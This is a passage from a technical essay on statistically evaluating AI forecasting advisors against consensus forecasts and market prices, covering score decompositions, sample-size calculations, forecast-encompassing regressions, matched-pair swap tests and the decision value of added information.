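|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident consensus | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.090 | 0.1825 |
| The same, corrected to 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Independent advisor | 0.25 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Informed advisor | 0.25 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.143 |

An advisor that only corrects the consensus's overconfidence has a skill score of 0.12 against the overconfident consensus, higher than the informed advisor's 0.11 against a calibrated one. The informed advisor would lead the overconfident consensus by 0.040, and more than half of that lead would come from correcting the overconfidence. An evaluator can remove this part by recalibrating the consensus on its past record before comparing the advisor with it.

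Resolution can also miss what an advisor adds to the consensus. The independent advisor's resolution is less than half that of the consensus, yet an overseer who combines the two forecasts does better than with either alone. Murphy's formula evaluates one forecaster at a time, so it cannot show that two forecasts contain different information.

The split also needs plenty of data. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that computing it from a finite sample overstates what recalibration could achieve. The observed frequency in a small group differs from the true one by chance, and the formula counts the difference as miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 350 questions and the evaluator sorts the answers into ten equal bands of probability, the reliability term will be about 0.005 on average, when it should be zero. In a simulation by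 Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, one artificial forecaster had almost the same resolution as the simulated market and a lower, and therefore better, reliability term (0.0051 against 0.0079). On 350 questions, a difference of that size could easily be noise.

### How much a departure should earn

An advisor that never departs from the reference view scores exactly zero against it. A simple rule gives how much an advisor should gain when it does depart.

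If the event happens on a fraction q of the questions where the reference probability is b and the advisor gives p, the advisor's average lead on those questions is (b − q)² − (p − q)². This is the same expression as before, with a frequency in place of a belief. When p = q, the lead is (b − p)². So if p = q for every combination of b and p, the advisor's average lead over all questions equals the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the reference probabilities.

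That is why the informed advisor's lead and its mean squared departure are both 0.017. It departs from the consensus by 0.103 on the 62% of questions where its signals agree and by 0.168 on the other 38%.

An advisor can be calibrated and still score worse than the consensus. When the independent advisor forecasts 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. Its mean squared departure from the consensus is 0.101, but its score is 0.050 worse. When it forecasts 70% and the consensus is 80%, the event happens 90% of the time, so the advisor has moved away from the consensus in the wrong direction and scores 0.031 worse on average. When it forecasts 30% and the consensus is 80%, the event happens 63% of the time. The advisor is then right that the consensus is too high, but it goes much too far and scores 0.082 worse.

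An advisor that has real information but trusts it too much is likely to go too far. Suppose the right move is from b to q and the advisor moves k times that distance. It keeps a fraction k(2 − k) of the available gain. It keeps 75% if it moves half as far as it should or one and a half times as far, and nothing if it moves twice as far. Beyond that, it does worse than the reference. An Alpha Score near zero can therefore come from an advisor that has no real information or from one that overreacts to the information it has. The evaluator can distinguish them by comparing the lead with the mean squared departure, because an echo has small departures and an overreacting advisor has large ones.

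### How many questions it takes

These leads are averages over many questions, and luck can hide them in a short test. On a single question the lead is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)x

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Only the last term depends on the outcome. The variance of x is q(1 − q), so the variance of the lead is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². A bolder advisor gives the evaluator more to measure and also more noise. An echo has no variance at all, and a thousand questions reveal as much about its own knowledge as one does, which is nothing.

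Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real lead and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test. The required number of questions is then about 6.18 times the variance, divided by the square of the lead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume even odds and a departure of 0.15 on every question, which gives a variance of 0.0225. Detecting a lead of 0.02 then requires 348 questions, hence their figure of about 350.

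They keep the departure at 0.15 for every size of lead, which makes small leads look harder to detect than they need to be. A departure of 0.15 that produces a lead of only 0.005 is mostly error. When an advisor departs by the right amount, its lead is (b − p)², so a smaller lead means smaller departures and less noise. At even odds, the required number is then about 6.18 divided by the lead.

| True lead | Questions, departure fixed at 0.15 | Questions, departures of the right size |
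|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,570 | 1,240 |
| 0.01 | 1,390 | 620 |
| 0.02 | 350 | 310 |
| 0.03 | 155 | 210 |
| 0.05 | 56 | 120 |

For the informed advisor, the variance averages 0.0124 over the four situations and the lead is 0.0174, so about 250 questions are needed. This is fewer than 350 partly because the outcome is fairly predictable on questions where both signals agree.

All of this assumes that the advisor and the consensus answer the same questions, so that a lucky or unlucky outcome affects both. If the evaluator scored them on separate sets of questions, the noise in the two averages would no longer cancel, and showing the same lead would take about 2,100 questions per set.

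The questions also have to be independent. Ten questions about one election may all depend on the same swing in the vote. If questions come in groups of five and the leads within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the informed advisor needs about 560 questions instead of 250.

Few published tests are this large. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, three artificial forecasters built around the true probabilities beat the simulated market by 0.003 to 0.005 over about 350 questions, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

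### AI forecasters against people

The company Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots answers the same questions as ten professional forecasters. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. On yes-or-no questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. This score is the logarithmic counterpart of the Alpha Score, with the professionals as the reference.

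Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means the probability was typically about a quarter of one percent lower.

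The two-sided p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, so the test found no sign of a difference. But a p-value that high for a gap of 0.26 points implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is also compatible with a true gap of 6 points in either direction. Even a 6-point gap would be far smaller than the mid-2025 gap.

The result also depends on picking the right bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On a leaderboard of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

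Other comparisons with people gave similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The difference from superforecasters was not statistically significant for the leading system, from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), or for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup as of late August. A year earlier de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

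Good Judgment objects that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database alone. It adds that nobody has checked whether the leading systems forecast independently or rework market prices. The second objection matters more here because an advisor that reworks a good price can match superforecasters without adding any information to that price. Dominus found no ForecastBench entry that reliably beat the price it had received.

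### AI forecasters against markets

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI agents forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before each kickoff. The reference was the betting market, with the bookmaker's margin removed. The Brier score adds the squared errors for the three possible results (a win for either team or a draw), so a forecast that gives each result a probability of one third scores 0.667.

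The market scored 0.469, the best agent 0.471 and the worst agent 0.483. For the 32 knockout matches, the researchers used opening odds. These were probably older than the agents' information, so using them, if anything, favoured the agents.

The gap between the market and the best agent is too small to mean much. Even if that agent had typically differed from the market by only one percentage point per result, the standard error over 104 matches would be about 0.002, which is larger than the gap. On the logarithmic score, two of the agents did slightly better than the market. There is stronger evidence that the agents followed the odds closely, and they scored much as forecasts that nearly copied the market would. Their probabilities for a win by the first-named team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, and all four picked the same most likely result in 92% of the matches.

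Profit is a poor substitute for a score difference because it depends on the size and choice of bets as well as on the forecasts. When the four agents placed virtual bets, their returns ranged from −18% to +10%, although their Brier scores lay within 0.012 of one another. The agent with the worst return had the best Brier score. It mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time.

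A single average can also hide cases where AI forecasters beat the market. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets from the exchange Kalshi, at five points between each market's opening and close. The models could search the web for material from before the forecast date but did not see the price. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an overall skill score of −0.07 against the price, averaged over scores that varied widely.

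| Market price | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models ahead of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | +0.30 | +0.22 | 7 of 10 |
| 10 to 20 points away | +0.07 | −0.001 | 2 of 10 |
| 20 to 40 points away | −0.19 | −0.43 | 0 of 10 |
| More than 40 points away | −0.69 | −1.07 | 0 of 10 |

Timing made a similar difference. Four of the ten models outscored the price just after a market opened, but all ten were far behind it just before the market closed. Early prices may be based on few trades, while late prices reflect news that a web search can miss.

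The negative skill scores in the bottom row exaggerate Claude's losses because the ratio divides by a very small reference score. If prices above 90% or below 10% are well calibrated, their Brier score is at most 0.09, so a skill score of −0.69 is a loss of at most 0.062 per question. Near 50%, the market's Brier score is about 0.25, so a skill score of +0.30 is a gain of about 0.075. Measured as a difference in Brier scores, Claude's gain where the market was unsure is at least as large as its loss where the market was nearly certain.

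It is less certain that the gain near 50% reflects new information. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the 129 forecasts in that row include repeated forecasts on the same markets. Also, 73% of all markets resolved to "no". If the markets priced near 50% also mostly resolved to "no", a model that tended to answer "no" would have gained something just by correcting the price's calibration. Claude's large disagreements with the price do fit the same pattern, though. When Claude differed from the price by more than 20 points, it was closer to the truth 81% of the time on markets near 50% and 20% of the time on markets near certainty.

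These were models from late 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts more recent AI forecasters level with or ahead of the best people on ordinary questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialized systems. The exceptions are conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, and questions about AI itself. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. On a question about AI, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A forecast of 5% scores 0.9025 on that question, close to the worst possible, and its skill score against the other forecasters is zero.

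## Testing whether the advice adds information to the reference view

The independent advisor in the running example has a skill score of −0.31 against the consensus, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gives a better score than the consensus alone. An evaluator who kept only the advisors that beat the consensus would drop it. To find such advisors, the evaluator has to test whether the consensus encompasses the advice, meaning that no combination of the two improves on the consensus.

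### Letting past questions set the weights

Economists test for encompassing with a regression, which finds the weights that would have given the best combined forecast on past questions. If b is the reference view, p the advisor's forecast and x the outcome (1 or 0), the regression is

x = α + β₁b + β₂p + error

and the fitted α, β₁ and β₂ are the numbers that make the average squared error as small as possible. That average is the Brier score of the combined forecast. Fair and Shiller proposed this form, in which both weights are free. If β₂ is clearly above zero, the advice contains something useful that the reference view lacks.

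The Economics Network's teaching guide *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* describes a forecast's error as the information it failed to capture. Chong and Hendry's 1986 test therefore regresses the reference view's error, x − b, on the rival forecast p. This is the same regression with the weight on the reference fixed at 1. A third common version makes the two weights sum to 1, so the combination is a weighted average.

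The running example is simplest if we measure everything from 0.5. The consensus is then +0.3 or −0.3, the independent advisor's forecast is +0.2 or −0.2, and the constant α drops out.

| Regression | Weight on consensus | Weight on independent advisor | Brier score of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights free (Fair–Shiller) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.143 |
| Consensus weight fixed at 1 (Chong–Hendry) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.144 |
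| Weights sum to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.154 |

The consensus alone scores 0.160. The free regression scores 0.143, the same as the informed advisor, because here it reproduces Bayes' rule exactly. When both forecasts point to yes, the regression gives 0.5 + 0.89 × 0.3 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.903.

The free weights add up to 1.57. Two independent signals that agree justify more confidence than either does alone, but a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.7 cannot exceed 0.8. Weights that sum to 1 therefore capture only about a third of what the independent advisor adds.

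Averages do have a convenient formula. If the reference scores B, the advisor scores A, and D is the mean squared difference between their forecasts, an average with weight w on the advisor scores

(1 − w)B + wA − w(1 − w)D

and the best weight is ½ − (A − B)/2D. An advisor therefore deserves some weight in an average as long as its score is worse than the reference's by less than D. The independent advisor's score is 0.050 worse and D is 0.101, which gives the weight of 0.25 in the table.

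In the free regression, the informed advisor gets a weight of 1 and the consensus gets 0, so the advisor's forecast encompasses the consensus. This happens because the informed advisor has already used the consensus signal. Even so, either advisor lets an overseer who already has the consensus improve from 0.160 to 0.143, a gain of 0.017.

The echo adds nothing, and the regression cannot determine its weight. Since p and b are the same number, weights of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. Some software drops one of the two forecasts and some reports an arbitrary split, so an evaluator should look at the combination's score, which stays at 0.160. A near-echo causes a milder form of this problem. If an advisor's forecasts have a correlation of 0.994 with the price, as GPT-4.5's did, the standard error of its weight is about nine times as large as it would be if they were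 uncorrelated with the price.

For other advisors, the regression needs less data than a comparison of scores. It takes about 250 questions to show that the informed advisor outscores the consensus, but only about 63 to show that it deserves some weight. The regression tests whether the score improves when the forecast moves slightly from the consensus toward the advisor's forecast, rather than all the way to it. The improvement from a small move in the right direction is twice as large relative to its noise as the improvement from the full move, so the regression needs only a quarter as many questions.

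### The versions for probability forecasts

Economists developed these tests for quantities such as inflation. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, adapted all three to probabilities. Their version for the quadratic (Brier) score is the least-squares regression above. The version for the logarithmic score chooses the weights that minimize the average logarithmic penalty, which is maximum likelihood estimation. In their simulations, one forecast encompassed another under the logarithmic score whenever it did under the quadratic score. However, the logarithmic test gives more false alarms in small samples. With 25 forecasts, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of about 11%.

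The choice between free weights and weights restricted to sum to one matters more. Clements and Harvey simulated pairs of forecasts in which the second added no information to the first, but both were biased and made poor use of their information. The restricted test wrongly found a contribution 14% of the time with 100 forecasts and 33% of the time with 500, compared with 7% and 5% for the free test. More data made the restricted test worse because the second forecast did improve the average, by offsetting the first one's faults. Clements and Harvey recommend the free test.

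A linear combination can also give impossible probabilities. With the free weights from the running example, a consensus of 0.98 and an advisor's forecast of 0.95 would combine to 1.23. A logistic regression on the log odds of the two forecasts avoids this. In the running example, its weights are both exactly 1, because under Bayes' rule the log odds of independent signals add when the starting odds are even.

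Clements and Harvey applied the free test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists state the probability that US output will fall. They compared the forecasts of five frequent respondents with the average forecast of all respondents. For the next quarter, the average encompassed four of the five. The fifth, who had made 104 forecasts, seemed to add something to it (p = 0.02 on the quadratic score), but five tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 10% of the time.

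A statistical model whose only input was the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did better than most of the individuals. It added information to the economists' average for both the next quarter and four quarters ahead. For four quarters ahead, there was no sign that the economists' average added anything to the model.

### Recalibrating the reference first

An advisor that only corrects an overconfident consensus can also get a positive weight in a regression. Suppose the consensus forecast is always 0.95 or 0.05 but favors the correct outcome only 80% of the time. When the consensus is 0.95, the advisor picks 0.9 or 0.7 at random, with equal probability. When the consensus is 0.05, it picks 0.1 or 0.3 in the same way. The sum-to-one regression gives this advisor a weight of 0.69 and improves the score from 0.1825 to 0.167. The free regression gives the advisor zero weight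 because that regression can correct the consensus directly, by moving it a third of the way toward 0.5.

The free regression can only make linear corrections to a reference, though. Suppose that when a market's price is 50%, 70% or 90%, the event happens 50%, 85% or 90% of the time, respectively. The regression would give all the weight to an advisor that reported the second set of numbers, even though anyone could work them out from the market's track record.

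The evaluator should therefore recalibrate the reference before running the test. They use earlier questions to fit a curve relating the reference forecast to how often the event happened, then use that curve to correct every reference forecast. The advisor then has to improve on the corrected reference. With a calibrated reference, the three regressions also give the same answer about whether the advice deserves any weight, though not about how much.

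Another safeguard is to compare against a control that is refitted in the same way but without the new information. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, studied whether notices from Australia's electricity market operator, read by a language model, improve a numerical model's forecasts of sudden price rises. They compared the version with notices against a control that refitted the numerical model without any text, and against a version whose text features came from simple fixed rules. On data from 2022 to 2024, the notices improved the numerical model's forecasts for the next 24 hours, but the fixed rules did almost as well as the language model. In a later test, from August to October 2026, the notices improved on the text-free control by 0.37%, with a 95% interval from −9.74% to +1.39%. The control was imperfect because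 its refit was much simpler than that of the version with notices.

### AI forecasts combined with market prices

Alur and colleagues ran the sum-to-one regression on the market price and the forecasts of their own system, the AIA Forecaster. They scored each question with weights fitted to all the other questions.

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Market price | Combination | Weight on the forecaster (95% interval) |
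|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid markets (1,610 questions) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Easier ForecastBench markets (76 questions) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

On the liquid markets, the AIA Forecaster resembles the independent advisor. Its score was 0.015 worse than the price's, but combining its forecasts with the price improved on the price alone by 0.005. The averaging formula implies that its forecasts typically differed from the price by about 20 percentage points, so it was clearly not copying the price.

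The forecaster's weight of 0.33 is less certain than it looks. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates. The five questions about a market share one outcome, so when one is left out, the other four still influence the weights. If the bootstrap behind the interval also treated the questions as separate, the true interval could be up to 2.2 times as wide, and at that width it would include zero. The published intervals are also inconsistent. Two weights that sum to 1 should have mirror-image intervals, but the market's interval of 0.53 to 0.80 implies a lower limit of 0.20 for the forecaster, not the published 0.12.

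Requiring the weights to sum to one may understate the forecaster's contribution, as it does for the independent advisor, or overstate it if the market price was poorly calibrated. Alur and colleagues chose this rule because it makes the weights easy to interpret, not because it gives the best combination.

On the easier questions, combining the forecaster with the market price scored worse than the forecaster alone, and Alur and colleagues concluded that the price added nothing. But with 76 questions, the interval for the price's weight runs from 0 to 0.58. The forecaster's score of 0.075 matches the score of the version whose prompt included the market price, while the version without the price scored 0.085. If the regression used the version with the price, the price received little weight because the forecast already contained it.

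Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested whether GPT-5.1 adds information to the prices of Kalshi markets in which people bet on whether a company will use a particular word in its next earnings call. They gave the model the price from a week before each call, the transcript of the previous call and recent news, and told it to treat the price as a starting point and revise it. Over 856 markets, the model scored 0.1470 and the price scored 0.1402. A weighted average of the two, with weights of 0.7 on the price and 0.3 on the model chosen on separate data, scored 0.1392.

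That is an improvement of 0.0010, or 0.7%. The three scores imply that the model typically moved the price by about 12 points, which would give the improvement a standard error of roughly 0.0009 if all the markets were independent. The true standard error is probably larger, because the 856 markets concerned only 70 earnings calls. The paper's text gives the market's score as 0.1441 in one place, which would make the improvement five times as large, but the results tables give 0.1402.

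A single weight may also work poorly in these markets. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where the model and the price were on opposite sides of 50%. The model was closer to the truth in 22 of 38 cases when the price was between 50% and 70%, and in only 1 of 14 when the price was above 70%. These samples are small, but they suggest giving the model more weight when the market is uncertain, which is also when AI forecasters did best against Kalshi prices in the TimeSeek tests.

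### Swapping forecasts between matched cases

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tests whether human experts add anything to what an algorithm could learn from recorded data. Unlike a regression, the test doesn't assume a particular formula for combining forecasts. If an expert adds nothing, the expert's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes among cases with identical recorded data, a property called *conditional independence*. Swapping the predictions between two such cases should then not make them less accurate on average.

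1. The evaluator finds pairs of cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. The evaluator recalculates the expert's average error.
4. The evaluator repeats the second and third steps many times. The p-value is roughly the proportion of swapped data sets in which the error is at least as low as the expert's real error.

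The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home. The doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. The rule would have caught 98% of the serious cases, and the doctors caught 99%.

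A hospital that looked only at accuracy might therefore replace the doctors' judgment with the rule. It would lose the doctors' ability to tell apart patients who are identical on the characteristics the score uses. In the swap test, among 1,808 pairs of patients matched on the nine characteristics, 66 swaps would have increased the number of errors and 4 would have reduced it (p < 0.001). The match was not exact in 265 of the pairs, but the result was similar for the 1,000 closest pairs, which all matched exactly. Among those, 42 swaps would have increased the errors and 2 would have reduced them. One possible reason is that doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

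To test an AI against a human, an evaluator can reverse the roles. Alur and colleagues point out that the recorded data can be a single number, such as another forecaster's prediction. Here that number is the overseer's prior. The evaluator pairs questions on which the overseer stated the same prior and swaps the AI advisor's forecasts within each pair.

In the running example, the evaluator would pair questions on which the consensus is 0.8 and swap the advisor's two forecasts within each pair. A swap changes the independent advisor's error only if both the outcomes and its forecasts differ between the two questions. Out of 100 pairs, about 16 swaps would increase its error and 3 would reduce it. The echo forecasts 0.8 on both questions in every pair, so no swap changes its error.

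The same is true of any advisor that only recalibrates the consensus, because it gives the same number to both questions in a pair. The swap test therefore needs no separate recalibration, but it does need closely matched pairs. If the evaluator pairs a question that has a consensus of 60% with one at 75%, an advisor that merely repeats the consensus will appear to predict which event is more likely. Most pairs also contribute nothing to the test, and the p-value does not measure how much the advisor adds.

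An AI that passes this test has provided information beyond the overseer's stated probability, but not necessarily beyond what the overseer knew. It may have used a public fact that the overseer had read but given too little weight. To distinguish new information from better use of known facts, the evaluator would also have to match questions on what the overseer had read, and good matches become rare as the number of items to match on grows.

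The test is harder to interpret when the expert acts instead of predicting. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to a trial at Georgia State University, in which an algorithm flagged students at risk and human advisors decided how to help. The advisors recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they used in each of 5,269 meetings. The researchers tested whether the choice of intervention was related to a student's later grades or persistence, given the data available to an algorithm. Five kinds passed at p < 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce one pass in 20 tests on average.

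Passing this test does not prove that the advisors chose well. An intervention can be related to later grades because advisors offered it to the right students, or because it would have changed anyone's grades. A helpful intervention may even appear harmful if advisors offer it mainly to students in trouble. Schechtman and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell which explanation is right from records of data, actions and outcomes alone, and they also used the advisors' written comments, which showed advisors responding to things like money problems and career plans. The same ambiguity arises when an AI advisor's warnings lead people to prevent the event it forecast.

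### Weights that mislead

Adding an advisor to a regression can never worsen the fit on the questions used to fit it, because the advisor's weight can always be set to zero, so the test is whether the advisor improves forecasts on new questions. Estimating the constant and two weights adds about 3 × 0.143 ÷ n to the combined forecast's error on new questions, where n is the number of questions used for fitting. In the running example, this added error cancels the whole gain of 0.017 when n is about 25. With a few dozen questions, an evaluator may do better to choose cautious weights in advance than to estimate them.

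Weights that fit one period may also fail in the next. In *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, Mohanty (2026) had a language model rate how important each day's headlines were for US stocks. Mohanty tested whether these ratings improved forecasts of the next day's risk beyond what option prices already implied, using two stock funds and two measures of risk. Mohanty fitted the four weights on the ratings to 2022 data and did not allow them to be negative. All four came out as zero, so the 856 ratings Mohanty had already bought for later days could not affect the forecasts. When Mohanty allowed negative weights, all four became negative, and all four combined forecasts did slightly worse than the baseline in 2023 to 2026, although the differences could have been chance.

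A count of headlines, which is easy to produce, improved one of Mohanty's four forecasts even after a correction for multiple tests, but it made two others worse. An evaluator who includes a simple control like this can see whether a more elaborate advisor adds anything beyond it. Other public forecasts can also serve as controls, because an advisor may have found and copied them, as Paleka and colleagues warned. An advisor that copies the reference itself gets no credit in the regression, but one that copies a different crowd's forecast can get a large weight. Adding that forecast to the regression as a third term would remove the credit for copying it.

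Large data sets can contain very few separate events. The 2026 test of electricity forecasts covered 30,720 combinations of time and region, but only five price spikes began in that period, on three days. A spike followed within 24 hours for 1.56% of forecasts, down from 14.0% in the earlier data, so the test conditions also differed from those in the models' training data. Resampling whole blocks of time to calculate intervals keeps related forecasts together. Lin and colleagues used three-day blocks, and Mohanty used 20-day blocks. For forecasts about markets, each block would contain all the questions about one market, company or election.

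With so few events, a weight that is not significantly different from zero is only weak evidence that the advice adds no information. In one of Clements and Harvey's simulations, two forecasts drew on equally important pieces of information. The free test detected the second forecast's contribution in 40% of samples of 50 forecasts, 63% of samples of 100 and 88% of samples of 200. When Clements and Harvey tested the economists' forecasts for four quarters ahead, the average seemed to encompass each economist's forecasts and, on the quadratic score, each economist's forecasts seemed to encompass the average. They took this as a sign that the forecasts contained similar information, but with 63 to 100 forecasts per person, low power could produce the same result.

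In a very large sample, an advisor's weight can be statistically significant even when the advisor adds very little. Suppose the independent advisor's signal were right only 52% of the time and it honestly reported 0.52 or 0.48. Its weight in the free regression would be 0.64, almost the same as the 0.68 it would get with a signal that is right 70% of the time. But it would improve the Brier score by only 0.00016, about a hundredth of the improvement from the 70% signal. With about 6,000 questions, an evaluator would probably find the weight statistically significant. The weight shows how far to trust each point of the advisor's departure from 0.5, and this advisor departs by only 0.02. The evaluator should therefore report the improvement in the score on new questions next to the weight, although that improvement does not show whether the advice would change any particular decision.

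## Working out what the added information is worth to a decision

Advice can improve a forecast without changing what anyone does. In the running example, when the consensus is 0.8, the informed advisor moves the probability to either 0.903 or 0.632. An overseer who acts whenever an event is more likely than not will act in both cases, so the advice is worth nothing to them.

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the best expected payoff with the advice minus the best expected payoff without it. Both payoffs assume that the overseer makes ideal use of whatever information they have. The value can never be negative, because an ideal overseer can ignore useless advice.

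Suppose a second overseer gains 0.3 by acting when the event happens, loses 0.7 by acting when it doesn't, and gets nothing by not acting. If the event has probability q, acting gains 0.3q − 0.7(1 − q) = q − 0.7 on average, so this overseer should act only when q is above 0.7. With the consensus alone, they act in the half of cases where it is 0.8 and earn an average of 0.1 in those cases, or 0.05 per case overall. With the informed advisor, they act only in the 31% of cases where both signals favor the event, and earn an average of 0.203 in those cases, or 0.063 per case overall. The advice is worth the difference, 0.013 per case. All of it comes from the 19% of cases where the advisor's probability is 0.632 and the overseer avoids an average loss of 0.068 by not acting.

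The same calculation works for any threshold c, if the overseer gains 1 − c when right and loses c when wrong. The informed advisor is worth most, 0.032 per case, when c is 0.8 or 0.2, because the consensus alone then sometimes leaves the overseer indifferent between acting and not acting. It is worth nothing when c is between 0.368 and 0.632. It is also worth nothing when c is above 0.903, because even its most confident forecast then doesn't justify acting.

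The Brier score averages over all these decisions. Someone who correctly believes the probability is q earns q²/2 on average if they face every threshold from 0 to 1 equally often. For calibrated forecasts of the same questions, the Brier score falls by exactly as much as the average of q² rises. So the informed advisor's Brier score lead of 0.017 is twice what that lead is worth on average over all thresholds. An evaluator who knows the overseer's threshold should instead calculate the value at that threshold.

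### What a signal adds to decisions people already make

An evaluator usually can't observe everything an overseer knows, but can observe what the overseer decides. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the decisions as evidence of what information the overseer used. If the overseer has used a piece of information, their decisions should vary with it. The *agent-complementary information value* of a signal is the best expected payoff from the signal and the overseer's decisions together, minus the best expected payoff from the decisions alone. It is near zero if the signal has no bearing on the outcome or if the overseer has already used it. Both payoffs assume ideal use of the available information, so correcting an overseer's overconfidence doesn't by itself count as added value.

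To estimate this value, the evaluator fits two prediction models to past cases, one using only the person's decisions and the other also using the signal. Each prediction implies a best action, and the estimate is the average difference in payoff between the two sets of actions. The estimate varies with the type of model. On one set of medical data, three common types gave estimates of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the same signal, and the type with the best forecasts gave the lowest.

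Guo and colleagues also define a version for single cases, the expected gain across cases where the advice takes a particular value. For the overseer who acts above 0.7, a forecast of 0.632 from the informed advisor is worth 0.068, while a forecast of 0.903 is worth nothing because the overseer would have acted anyway.

Often nobody can state the payoffs exactly. A doctor may know that missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, but not by how much. The evaluator can then repeat the calculation with a family of *V-shaped scoring rules*. Each rule has a single kink at the probability where the user switches between two actions, so it corresponds to one threshold in the running example. For any decision about a yes-or-no event, the payoff from ideal use of a signal is a weighted mixture of the payoffs under these rules. So if one advisor is worth at least as much as another at every kink,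 it is worth at least as much for every such decision. The informed advisor passes this test against the echo. Many pairs of advisors can't be ranked this way, because one helps cautious users more and the other helps bold users more.

Guo and colleagues applied these methods to chest X-rays. They adapted five image models to predict heart problems, using blood tests as the correct answer, and compared them with radiologists' reports on 12,229 images that the models had not seen. Every model provided information that the radiologists' decisions had not used, worth at least 20% of what an ideal user could gain from the reports and all five models' predictions together. The reports also added value to every model's predictions. VisionTransformer did better than the other four models at every kink, though only slightly better on the Brier score.

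The 20% figure may overstate what the radiologists missed, because an automatic tool had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", which discards most of its detail. The radiologists were also writing ordinary reports and weren't trying to predict blood test results.

### Standalone and marginal value

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from what a person knows instead of what they decide. If a doctor saw a warning sign and ignored it, an AI that points it out adds value to the doctor's decisions but not to the doctor's knowledge. Amin and colleagues distinguish AI's *standalone value*, its worth to someone with no other information, from its *marginal value*, its worth to someone who already has the human's knowledge:

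marginal value = value of both together − value of the human's knowledge alone

An advisor's marginal value can be larger than its standalone value. Suppose that 0.1% of people have a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, with independent errors. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, each advisor is useful only in combination with the other. Similarly, the independent advisor's estimate never goes above 0.7, so an overseer who acts only above 0.7 gains nothing from it without the consensus. Combined with the consensus, it is worth 0.013 per case.

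*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which the task is to say whether two fair coins landed differently. Either coin alone gives no information about the answer, so an evaluator who tested one signal at a time would discard both, even though together they determine the answer.

The marginal value can also be much smaller than the standalone value. An AI that summarizes an X-ray may help a novice but add almost nothing for a radiologist who has just read it. An AI may therefore become more accurate only about things its user already knows. If an upgrade turned the independent advisor into the echo, its Brier score would improve from 0.210 to 0.160, but it would no longer add anything to the consensus.

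### How much of the value people obtain

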